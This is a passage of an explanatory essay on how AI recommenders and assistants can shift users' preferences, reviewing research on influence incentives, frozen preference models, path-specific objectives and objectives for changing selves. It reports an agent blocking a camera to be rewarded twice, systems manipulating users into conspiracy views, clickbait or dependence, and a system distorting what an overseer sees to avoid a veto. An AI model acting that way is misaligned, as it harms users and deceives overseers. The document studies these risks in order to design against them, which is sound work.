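*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test of whether language models change their minds as people do. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated every participant. When given participants' real starting views, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias, but typical errors for individuals ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Simulated participants changed their views more often than real ones,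 though by smaller amounts, and the models' rankings of how convincing the comments were were almost unrelated to people's.

When the models estimated people's starting views from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six failed to reproduce people's final views. This matters for long forecasts because each simulated step starts from the result of the one before. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which small errors accumulate until the simulated population no longer resembles the real one. A day-by-day forecast of six months of use would have about 180 steps, and each could add error.

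Language models may also be worst at simulating the people who resist influence. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both this message and the real one. The simulation was accurate for customers who eventually paid. Among those who did not, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest made it less eager on average, but it still exaggerated interest more for non-buyers than for buyers. A company that tested a persuasive chatbot on these simulated customers would probably overestimate how persuasive the chatbot was, and could not learn how people behave when they no longer want to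 continue.

Newer models may simulate users better, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people, found that general capability did not reliably make a simulator more faithful. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did. Training on human data seems more promising. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a good or a deliberately bad recommender. It then tested how simulators reacted to unfamiliar recommender behaviour, which a forecast of a new policy also requires. None was fully realistic, but those built from data adapted better than one that relied on a prompt alone.

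None of these studies compares a forecast of lasting preference change with the result of a randomised holdout. A company that already runs holdouts could make this comparison without exposing anyone to a new policy. The news app's team could train a forecasting model only on data from before the recommender's release and have it predict what each group would choose from the probe menu six months later. The true answers are 30% politics for recommender users and 25% for the holdout population, so the recommender's effect is 5 points. A forecast could get this difference right even if both levels were wrong, and predicting recommender users perfectly would not guarantee getting it right. The team would need to repeat the test on several past policies, including at least one that changed readers a great deal, because the simulated forecasts rated such policies too favourably.

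## Removing the incentive to change people

Designers can choose a training objective that does not reward the system for changing people, rather than one that penalises preference change. An influence incentive is any feature of an objective that rewards the system for changing people's preferences. For example, a recommender has an influence incentive if it gets more clicks from readers whose tastes have become easier to predict.

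A system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They contrast this with a system that has an incentive to keep preferences as they are. That system might hide a well-argued article because it could change a reader's mind, and Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

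### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Researchers look for these incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for the system's decision and for the reward it is trained to maximise. In the diagram for the news app, one arrow runs directly from the choice of articles to clicks, which are the reward. Another path runs from the choice of articles through readers' preferences to clicks.

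A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a website that picks five posts to recommend one after another. A visitor who doesn't click on a post leaves. Each cat post has a 50% chance of being clicked. The first panda post has only a 40% chance, but reading it makes visitors so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after that.

| Expected clicks | Five cat posts | Five panda posts |
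|---|---|---|
| Opinions respond to the posts | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Opinions stay as they were | 0.97 | 0.66 |

A system that maximises clicks will choose pandas, but only because they change the visitor's opinions.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define this kind of incentive formally. Let U be the reward and X something the system might influence, such as opinions. U(X_d) is the reward the system would get if it made its best decision but X responded as though it had made some other decision, d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

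E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here the best decision is to show panda posts, which get 2 clicks on average. If the visitor's opinions responded as though the site had shown cats, the same panda posts would get 0.66 clicks. The two numbers differ, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the visitor's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. Designers can therefore rule out the incentive by checking that no such path exists, without knowing any of the numbers. Finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

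A system has a control incentive on an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision to the outcome and from the outcome to its objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately. If the program cannot bring this about, it has no control incentive on the resignation. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) applies the same test to recommenders, which need both the ability and a motive to influence users. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition of intention, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a path runs through it.

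### Swapping systems between groups of users

Some systems don't act on an incentive to influence people because their training hides it. A recommender trained only on the next click, for example, doesn't learn that changing a reader today would bring more clicks next month. Krueger and colleagues showed that a small change to the training method can reveal the incentive.

The researchers used a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by one point. Cooperating is like working today to make a reader more predictable tomorrow. Agents trained only on their immediate reward should never cooperate, and with an ordinary learning method they almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the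 agents often learned to cooperate, because those that had cooperated on the previous step scored better and the method copied them.

Companies may do something similar without meaning to. A team that runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is also selecting on long-term results. It could select for influence on readers even if each version predicts only the next click.

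Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which the agents rotate through separate copies of the environment. On the news app, 20 recommenders would exchange groups of readers every day. If one recommender made its readers more predictable on Monday, a different recommender would get the benefit on Tuesday. In the simple game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

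### Rewarding against a frozen preference model

Everitt and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Developers train a separate model of what users want, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The recommender's posts can still change people's opinions, but those changes no longer affect its reward. In the panda example, the recommender would be scored on the bottom row of the table and would choose cats.

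The frozen model has to predict what the original user would click on. Suppose the website trains it on past visitors, many of whom saw several panda posts in a row. The model will learn that panda posts get a lot of clicks, so the system will again be rewarded for showing them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site showed it on its own. According to the comment about pandas, learning from only one post per user leaves much less data.

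Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, show that the usual diagram cannot distinguish a click model trained on single posts from one trained on ordinary logs. Both versions have the same arrows, and neither has a path from the recommendations through the user's changed opinions to the reward. Yet with ordinary logs, the way people respond to recommendations shapes the click model, which shapes what the recommender learns to do. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if the rules behind the reward and the other variables do not depend on one another in this way.

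One suggested test is whether the system would have learned a different policy if its actions had influenced people differently. A company could try this in simulation by training one recommender on users whose tastes respond to the feed and another on users whose tastes do not. If the two recommenders show different articles to readers with the same history, the first has probably adapted to its own influence on users' tastes.

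Even a well-made frozen model stops learning about people, and so risks locking them into the preferences they started with.

### Learning a reward that the system cannot influence

Many systems keep learning what people want while they act. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. The mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and the child will adopt whichever goal the parent names. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 points and as a doctor 1. A child who maximises points will ask the mother, even with a one-point penalty for asking her, and so is choosing a goal rather than learning one.

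A system like this may also avoid learning what people want. In one of the researchers' simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but an agent that had not asked gave banker and doctor equal weight. It learned to go straight for the banker's money and averaged 4.9 points by its own scoring. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's goal, which it would have adopted if it had asked. A news app with the same flaw would gain by never sending readers a survey that might show they wanted less politics.

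Armstrong and colleagues define two safeguards. A learning process is unriggable if the system's actions cannot change, on average, which reward function it learns. The process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts that the system's actions cannot alter, so the system's observations are only evidence about those facts.

An unriggable process can still give an agent an incentive to change what it is rewarded for. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

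One solution is to define the system's goal by a counterfactual. If we tell a system to maximise whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the goal that *would have been* in the envelope had we never turned it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its goal. A holdout population that doesn't use the system provides evidence of what people would have wanted without it, although the protection is weaker when the system's influence spills over to that group.

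Designers must decide a great deal in advance to make a system uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable system therefore gives people less opportunity to correct its goals after launch.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, bring these proposals into one framework. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs might be an example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had followed its baseline course, while everything else responded to the action as usual. With a for the action, ā for a default action and Z for people's preferences, the score is

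U(a, Z(ā))

Here Z(ā) is how preferences would develop under the default action.

The researchers demonstrate this with a game in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which runs beside a river. The agent can take the long route, try the short one, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
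| Take the long way | 1 point, game ends | 1 point, game ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, game ends |
| Push | Person falls in, 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short way and earns 10. The modified agent treats the person's position as delicate, so it scores every plan as if the person stays on the path. Under that assumption, pushing the person and then taking the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The loss of 9 points is intended, because the reward leaves out the harm to the person.

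Designers could have prevented this harm with an 11-point penalty for pushing, but only if they had known that pushing was bad and how bad it was. For preferences, that would mean deciding which ones people ought to have, something Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid.

The modified agent does not protect the person either. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way and collects 10 points. In a version where the agent sometimes acts at random, it occasionally pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short way.

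To apply the method to preferences, designers need an estimate of their baseline course that does not depend on the action they are scoring. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

- simulate how preferences would change under a trusted baseline policy
- use a rule for how preferences usually change
- hold preferences fixed, for example at their starting point

The frozen preference model corresponds to the last of these. Simulating a baseline policy accounts for preference changes that the system doesn't cause. Suppose a popular documentary is about to make everyone love pandas. A model frozen beforehand would still favour cat posts, whereas a path-specific objective with a good simulation would favour panda posts, because visitors would want them even without the system's influence.

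In the general method, each forecast starts from the person's preferences at the time of the decision. If the news app has already shifted a reader's preferences towards politics as a side effect, the next forecast starts from the shifted preferences. Small shifts can therefore accumulate, as they do when a company compares each update only with the previous version.

### Less drift, but not none

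Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues built. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users become more interested in the topics the system shows them. Users who get good recommendations also become more active. A population of neural networks learned to recommend articles over 2,000 steps, and every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst.

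The researchers used path-specific scores to choose which networks to copy. They treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly win people's loyalty through good service. In one version, they assumed that users kept their initial preferences. In another, they used a uniformly random recommender as the baseline, and in a third, they assumed that each user's liking for their favourite topic grew slightly at each step.

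Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training, with similar accuracy. The random baseline did slightly better than the other two. User loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as intended, and the extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

Context swapping reduced drift at first, partly by slowing learning. Later it improved accuracy and led to more drift. Farquhar and colleagues give two reasons why it works poorly over many steps. Each recommender eventually returns to the same group of users, so the incentive is weaker but still there. The groups also develop differently over time, so one group becomes a poor stand-in for how another would have developed.

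Some drift remained under every method, even with a recommender that chose at random, because people were assumed to come to like what they see. An accurate recommender also shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even if the recommender has no incentive to cause it.

### What experiments cannot identify

A path-specific score combines two worlds, with a person's preferences responding to the default action and everything else responding to the action the system took. Farquhar and colleagues explain that beyond a single time step, even a randomised experiment cannot in general identify such a score.

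The difficulty comes from variables that affect the reward both directly and through preferences. How often a reader visits the news app could be such a variable. Suppose half of all readers would visit daily under a new feed, and half under the default feed. Daily visitors come to like politics and other readers don't. Only readers who visit daily and like politics click on political articles.

The path-specific score combines each reader's visits under the new feed with their preferences under the default one. Half of all readers would click if the same readers would visit daily under both feeds, but none would if a different half would visit daily under each feed. An experiment would give identical results in both cases because each reader gets only one feed. Half of each group would visit daily, like politics and click.

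Designers must therefore rely on a simulation or on assumptions about how people's responses in the two worlds are related. An inaccurate simulation can still remove the incentive, as long as its estimate of people's preferences does not depend on the system's action. But the system may then serve preferences that nobody would have had.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a related problem that can bring manipulation back. A mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive mace. The player loses, decides the mace must be better than a sword, and buys a mace. To remove the incentive, designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

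However, watching the opponent also teaches the player how to use a mace. Opinion and skill always change together in the system's data, so the data don't show which one leads to the purchase. If the system models skill as the cause, holding opinion fixed makes no difference, and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces. Similarly, a news app's readers may learn more about politics as they come to prefer political news. An objective that holds their preferences fixed, but not their knowledge, could still reward the app for promoting political news.

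In reply, one of the researchers behind the path test agreed that a variable can be open to influence even if the system has no control incentive on it. They added "instrumental" to the term partly to make this clearer.

### When side effects are harmless

Removing the incentive protects people only if the system's unintended effects on them are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

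They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and are exposed to many conflicting influences. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because switching on the algorithm shifted people's political views. We do not know whether X's training contained a hidden incentive to influence people. If it did not, the shifts were side effects of predicting engagement, which does not require any plan to change people's views.

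A single example can show that preferences are unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues see no easy way to prove that they are stable. A company could at least test a particular system by comparing its users with a holdout population. If probe results still differed a lot between the two groups after the company removed the incentive, either the side effects would be large or the new objective would not be working as intended.

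### Incentives that remain

More recent work applies the path test to AI agents and advisers. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the outcome. They prove that when the agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the current state and its rating, but none on later states or rewards. A chatbot trained this way would gain nothing from making a user easier to please next week.

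In one test of MONA, an ordinary agent learned to block a camera to get rewarded twice for a task that should have been rewarded once, while the agent trained with MONA did the task as intended. None of the tests involved changing people's preferences. An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to manipulate whoever rates its actions, and the method cannot prevent flattery that earns a reward within a single reply.

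Advisers can also benefit from making people rely on them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser that can give either the most helpful answer or a flattering one that is slightly less useful but builds dependence. In the model, users who rely on the adviser rate the same answer higher. This bonus can make it worthwhile to build dependence, especially for an adviser that plans far ahead. Without the bonus, the adviser has no reason to do so. Developers could therefore try to base rewards on ratings that do not rise as users become more reliant, perhaps by asking people who have never used the adviser to rate its answers.

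The path test also treats honest and manipulative influence alike. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who observes an AI system's conduct and decides whether to veto it. The system can avoid a veto by behaving well or by distorting what the person sees. In both cases, a path leads from the system's conduct through the person's observations and decision to the outcome, so the test finds a possible control incentive.

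An objective that blocks this path removes the reward for earning trust as well as the reward for deception. Similarly, an AI maths tutor whose training ignored every change in a pupil's interests would have no incentive to make the pupil dislike other subjects, but it would also have no incentive to help the pupil enjoy algebra. To reward only the second change, its designers would have to decide which of the pupil's preferences should count.

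## Deciding which of a person's changing preferences to serve

A designer who knows exactly how a system has changed someone's preferences still has to decide which of them the system should serve. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then asked for some. The assistant could serve the preferences Alice had when she made the first request, the ones she has now, the ones she will have in a year, or the ones she would have had without the assistant, and these may conflict.

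### A decision model with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a formal model of this problem. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. In it, the system's action and the current situation determine how likely each next situation is, and the rule for scoring actions never changes. In their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the scores come from a person, and the system's actions can change how that person scores things. It has five parts:

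- S, the possible situations in the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the action
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that the person would give this step if their state of mind were θ

In this model, every self can score every step, including steps that a different self will live through. A man can say today what he thinks of an app feeding him conspiracy theories in five years, even if he would enjoy them by then. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy scores best with every reachable self, meaning every self that some policy could produce.

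A designer could treat the person's state of mind as part of the situation and keep one scoring rule, but would still have to choose which of the person's changing preferences to use when scoring each step. Using the preferences the person has at that step has serious problems, even though it is the obvious choice.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Conspiracy content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and inaction turns him back. His scores for a single step are:

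| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's momentary satisfaction, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and they argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning come close to it, because each click comes from the user's current self. If Bob begins with his original outlook, the totals are:

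| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once the system plans more than two steps ahead, it does best by converting him. Bob's original self objects only once, and after that the converted Bob, who approves, gives the scores. Even if the original Bob gave the first conspiracy video −1,000, converting him would still be the best plan for a system that looks 13 or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible selves and a permanent change. If the person's long-run average satisfaction after the change is higher than any average they could have without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

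Someone could accept this conclusion and say that converting Bob is right because he will be more satisfied. They would have to assume that a life's value is the sum of its moments, and that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

Summing the scores can even override a preference that all the selves share. In another example from the paper, a person's first self gives 5 points to inaction and 0 to influence, while the influenced self gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. Yet over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 points, while inaction earns only 15. The system changes the person because the new self gives higher scores to everything, but one cannot tell from the scores whether the new self is happier or just uses the scale differently.

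Another reply is that the original Bob should object more strongly the longer the system will run. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Serving the person as they were

A designer might instead score every step by the person's initial preferences, as a frozen preference model does, in the hope that changing the person will no longer raise the system's score. This works in the original Bob example, where the system then leaves him alone.

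But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he returned to his former outlook and no longer wanted that content, the system would make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

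Lock-in can involve active interference. In a variant of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a player comes to enjoy whichever job they do, and each soup requires three onions but only one plate. Suppose the player initially cares only about handling plates. A robot that serves this initial preference would stop the player from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding the onion would help the team, because the player might come to like handling onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward would instead keep the player away from the plates, because a player who likes handling onions can do their favourite job three times as often.

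A population could also get stuck without any system having an incentive to hold people back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate M of its user's values V and updates it gradually:

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

At each step, the user's values V also move towards the assistant's estimate M by α(M − V). Because M lags behind V, a larger α pulls people more strongly towards their earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues find that a fixed α can stop people from adapting as society changes, and that a more adaptive approach may reduce this risk. They assume this pull instead of measuring it, so the model shows how lock-in could spread but not how likely it is.

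### The reluctant poet

A person's preferences may change even if an AI serves only the ones they held at one particular time. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He has done nothing to become one, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

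A system that serves Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry, because he initially rates that life highest. This makes him someone who hates being a poet and rates every further step −10, but the system will keep encouraging him because it doesn't count his new opinion. In other versions of the case, it would make the same choice however unhappy the later Derek was.

Serving the preferences Derek would have developed without the assistant, instead of his initial ones, does not help. He would still be dreaming of poetry, so the system would still push him into it.

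Whether this is a failure is debatable. Some people would rather achieve their ambition and be miserable than be comfortable and never try, and a friend who encouraged Derek would not obviously have wronged him. But the case does show that a system can have an incentive to change people even if it ignores their later preferences.

### How far ahead the system plans

Converting Bob earns more reward only if the system looks at least three steps ahead, so a designer could try shortening its planning horizon. With a horizon of one step, the system compares −100 for converting Bob with +10 for leaving him alone, and leaves him alone. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps to achieve, because the system never discovers it during training.

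Clickbait attracts people at first and then makes them lose trust in what the system recommends. Suppose a trusting reader gives 2 points to a news story and 3 to clickbait. After one piece of clickbait, the reader becomes permanently disillusioned and gives 1 point to news and 0 to clickbait.

A system that plans only one day ahead shows clickbait on the first day and news afterwards, which earns 3 + 9 = 12 points over ten days. A system that plans all ten days shows news for nine days and clickbait on the last, when there is no future trust to lose, and earns 18 + 3 = 21. A system that makes a new plan every day, always looking at least two days ahead, never reaches the last day of its plan, so it shows only news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

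So a longer horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait while creating one for habits that take weeks to form. An incentive to influence the person can also appear and then disappear as the horizon lengthens. In one case that Carroll and colleagues constructed, the system cannot influence the person within one step. With a horizon of 2 to 5 steps it can, but it has no incentive to. The incentive exists from 6 to 15 steps and disappears from 16 steps onwards, because the person's satisfaction keeps falling after the change.

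It can also be hard to tell how short-sighted a system is. A recommender may choose one video at a time but pick the one predicted to lead to the most watch time over the whole session. That prediction depends on what the recommender will show next. If the company repeatedly deploys the system and retrains it on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough, its choices approach those of a system that plans the whole session. Real recommenders have noisier data and extra filters, which may weaken the effect.

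### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the score that a person with state of mind θ would give to step t. The person starts at θ₀ and ends at θ_H, and ξ is the path their state of mind takes. P₀ is a probability if the AI system does nothing, and V(π, θ) is the expected total score that a person in state θ gives to policy π. The first seven objectives are also averaged over chance outcomes.

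| Objective | Formula | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Maximise Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It pays to turn people into selves who give higher scores |
| Final | Maximise Σₜ rₜ(θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight | Earlier selves' objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Maximise Σₜ rₜ(θ₀) | Later changes cannot raise the score | Lock-in, and possibly miserable later selves |
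| Natural-shifts | Maximise Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) rₜ(θ) | People change anyway, so use the selves they would have become | No credit for helping people improve on that course, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time | Maximise Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) using only policies with P(ξ) = P₀(ξ) | Satisfaction is a safe target if the system cannot influence anyone | Excludes helpful influence and may leave only inaction |
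| Short-sighted | Maximise rₜ(θₜ) one step at a time | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to exploit changes in people | Immediate influence can still pay, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | Maximise Σₜ rₜ(θ*) | One state of mind, θ*, is the right judge | Someone has to identify θ*, and the system may push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | V(π, θ) ≥ V(π₀, θ) for every reachable θ | No possible self should lose from the system's existence | Often only inaction qualifies |

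Several existing methods resemble one of these objectives. Most deployed recommenders are roughly short-sighted. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers resembles the final objective, because people judge each answer after it has affected them. Path-specific objectives with a simulated baseline resemble natural-shifts. These matches are loose because the methods' designers mostly did not model changing preferences.

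The objectives recommend the following in the three cases, if Bob begins with his original outlook and showing news counts as inaction:

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, over several steps | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
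| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Short-sighted | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait until trust is lost |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

Only constrained real-time and ParetoUD avoid pushing anyone in all three cases, and they do so by choosing inaction every time. The privileged objective can also give these answers, but only if the designer chooses which self to trust case by case. For Bob, it must be the self he had before any influence. For the clickbait reader, it must be the disillusioned self that the clickbait created, because the earlier, trusting self keeps asking for more. Sparing Derek also requires trusting his later self. No simple rule, such as "trust the uninfluenced person",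 works in all three cases.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and they chose the payoffs themselves, so the results don't show how often real systems would go wrong. But one counterexample can show that an objective is not safe in general. They also assume that designers know every self's scores and how each action changes people. The disagreements remain even then, so better measurement would not remove them.

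The conclusion is weakest for the privileged objective. Carroll and colleagues accept that nothing is wrong with it if the designer chooses a self whose standards lead to good behaviour, so their objection is that choosing that self is hard. The failure of the eight objectives also doesn't prove that any other objective would fail.

### The same numbers with a different story

Another of their arguments applies to any general objective. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100.

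Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects, so an objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Real-time reward favours nudging Diana and converting Bob, while ParetoUD favours leaving both alone. No such objective can support the view that the trainer should nudge Diana but nobody should convert Bob.

An obvious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are usually false, exercise usually does people good, and Diana may have hired the trainer for this purpose. A model that included these facts could treat the cases differently. Carroll and colleagues reply that including every relevant fact would be very hard, especially as part of people's scores. They also note that people disagree about Diana's case, since she may have every right to rest undisturbed.

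The objection shows that formal methods can sometimes distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence. But adding facts about truth or consent to a model does not settle how the system should use them. A designer still has to decide that deceiving someone is worse than nagging them, and by how much. Reward scores and a description of how people change are therefore not enough to determine which influence is legitimate.

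### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD avoids choosing between selves by allowing only unambiguously desirable (UD) policies, which every reachable self rates at least as highly as inaction. Among these, the system must pick a Pareto-efficient policy, meaning that no other UD policy is better for some self and worse for none. The UD condition extends a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, in which people should agree both before and after a nudge that it benefits them.

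The objective does allow some influence. Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to do either, and Taylor would be glad of that choice afterward. Taylor the cook, Taylor the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to encourage either career, but does not determine which.

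Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always passes the first condition, but in Taylor's case it fails the second because another policy is better for everyone. Even so, ParetoUD may still often recommend inaction, a worry that Carroll and colleagues share.

The veto also doesn't apply to inaction. If a compulsive gambler's present self would rather keep betting, that self can veto an assistant's help, even if the recovered self would want that help. The more ways a system could change someone, the more possible selves there are who could veto an action. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when every action is vetoed, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

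### Weights, limits and the role of an assistant

Pettigrew's own theory of how people should choose for their changing selves takes a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves, so it does not require unanimity. If Bob's selves have fixed, equal weights, inaction averages −45 points per step and conspiracy content averages 0, so the system would convert him. It would leave him alone only if his original self had more than about 65% of the weight. Diana has the same numbers, so the trainer would nudge her only if her tired self had less than about 65%. Many people want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana, but to get both answers, the designer would have to decide what should happen in each case and then set the weights separately to match. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that treating a person as a collection of moments ignores the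 unity of a life.

Kanwal and Tran propose maximising a person's estimated well-being within limits on how the system may change them, instead of choosing between the person's selves. One limit caps both the total shift in preferences from a baseline and the shift at any single step. Another requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences not grow on average. If the conspiracy theories are false, the second limit would rule out converting Bob but still allow the trainer to nudge Diana, because it takes into account whether beliefs are accurate, which the scores leave out.

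A third limit is on how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back at the end. On its own, it would not protect Bob, because he would be a contented conspiracy theorist with no regrets. A policy has to meet all the limits, so the others might still protect him. But Kanwal and Tran leave the size of each limit open and describe their choice of limits as normative. They have not tested whether a real system could meet the limits and still be useful.

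The same problem arises with groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that less diverse preferences may be easier for a system to satisfy, which could give it an incentive to make people's preferences more alike. A limit on each person's average shift might not prevent this if many small shifts went in the same direction.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, proposes that developers train general-purpose assistants to meet shared standards for what a good assistant does, instead of targeting preferences. The assistants would still learn what each user wants. When someone faces a hard choice like Taylor's, such an assistant would help them choose with good information and leave the decision to them, without claiming to know which option is better. It would also let people's values develop without manipulating them. With Alice, it might remind her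 of her earlier request and ask whether she still stands by it, instead of refusing the fast food or soothing her worries.

This is closer to how people help friends whose wishes change, which they often do without a theory of whose preferences count. Training on human judgements of good assistance also seems more feasible than listing every self a person might become. But the standard covers Bob's case only if it specifies which ways of changing someone's values are acceptable, and the paper leaves that for society to decide.

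## Anchoring to what people would endorse on reflection

A designer who wants to rely on one version of a person could choose the person as they would be with full information and time to think. The system would then keep any preference change that this person would endorse, whatever caused it, and discount the rest. On the news app, politics rose from 20% of probe choices to 25% in the holdout population and 30% among recommender users. A team that discounts all induced change would aim for 25%. If readers would, on informed reflection, endorse 4 of the 5 points of baseline change and 3 of the 5 points of induced change, a team that follows endorsement would aim for 27%.

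This rule keeps a taste for jazz that a music app started and rejects a gambling compulsion that began among friends, whereas causal discounting does the opposite. But nobody can observe what a person would endorse on informed reflection, and philosophers disagree about what such endorsement means.

### Wanting to want something

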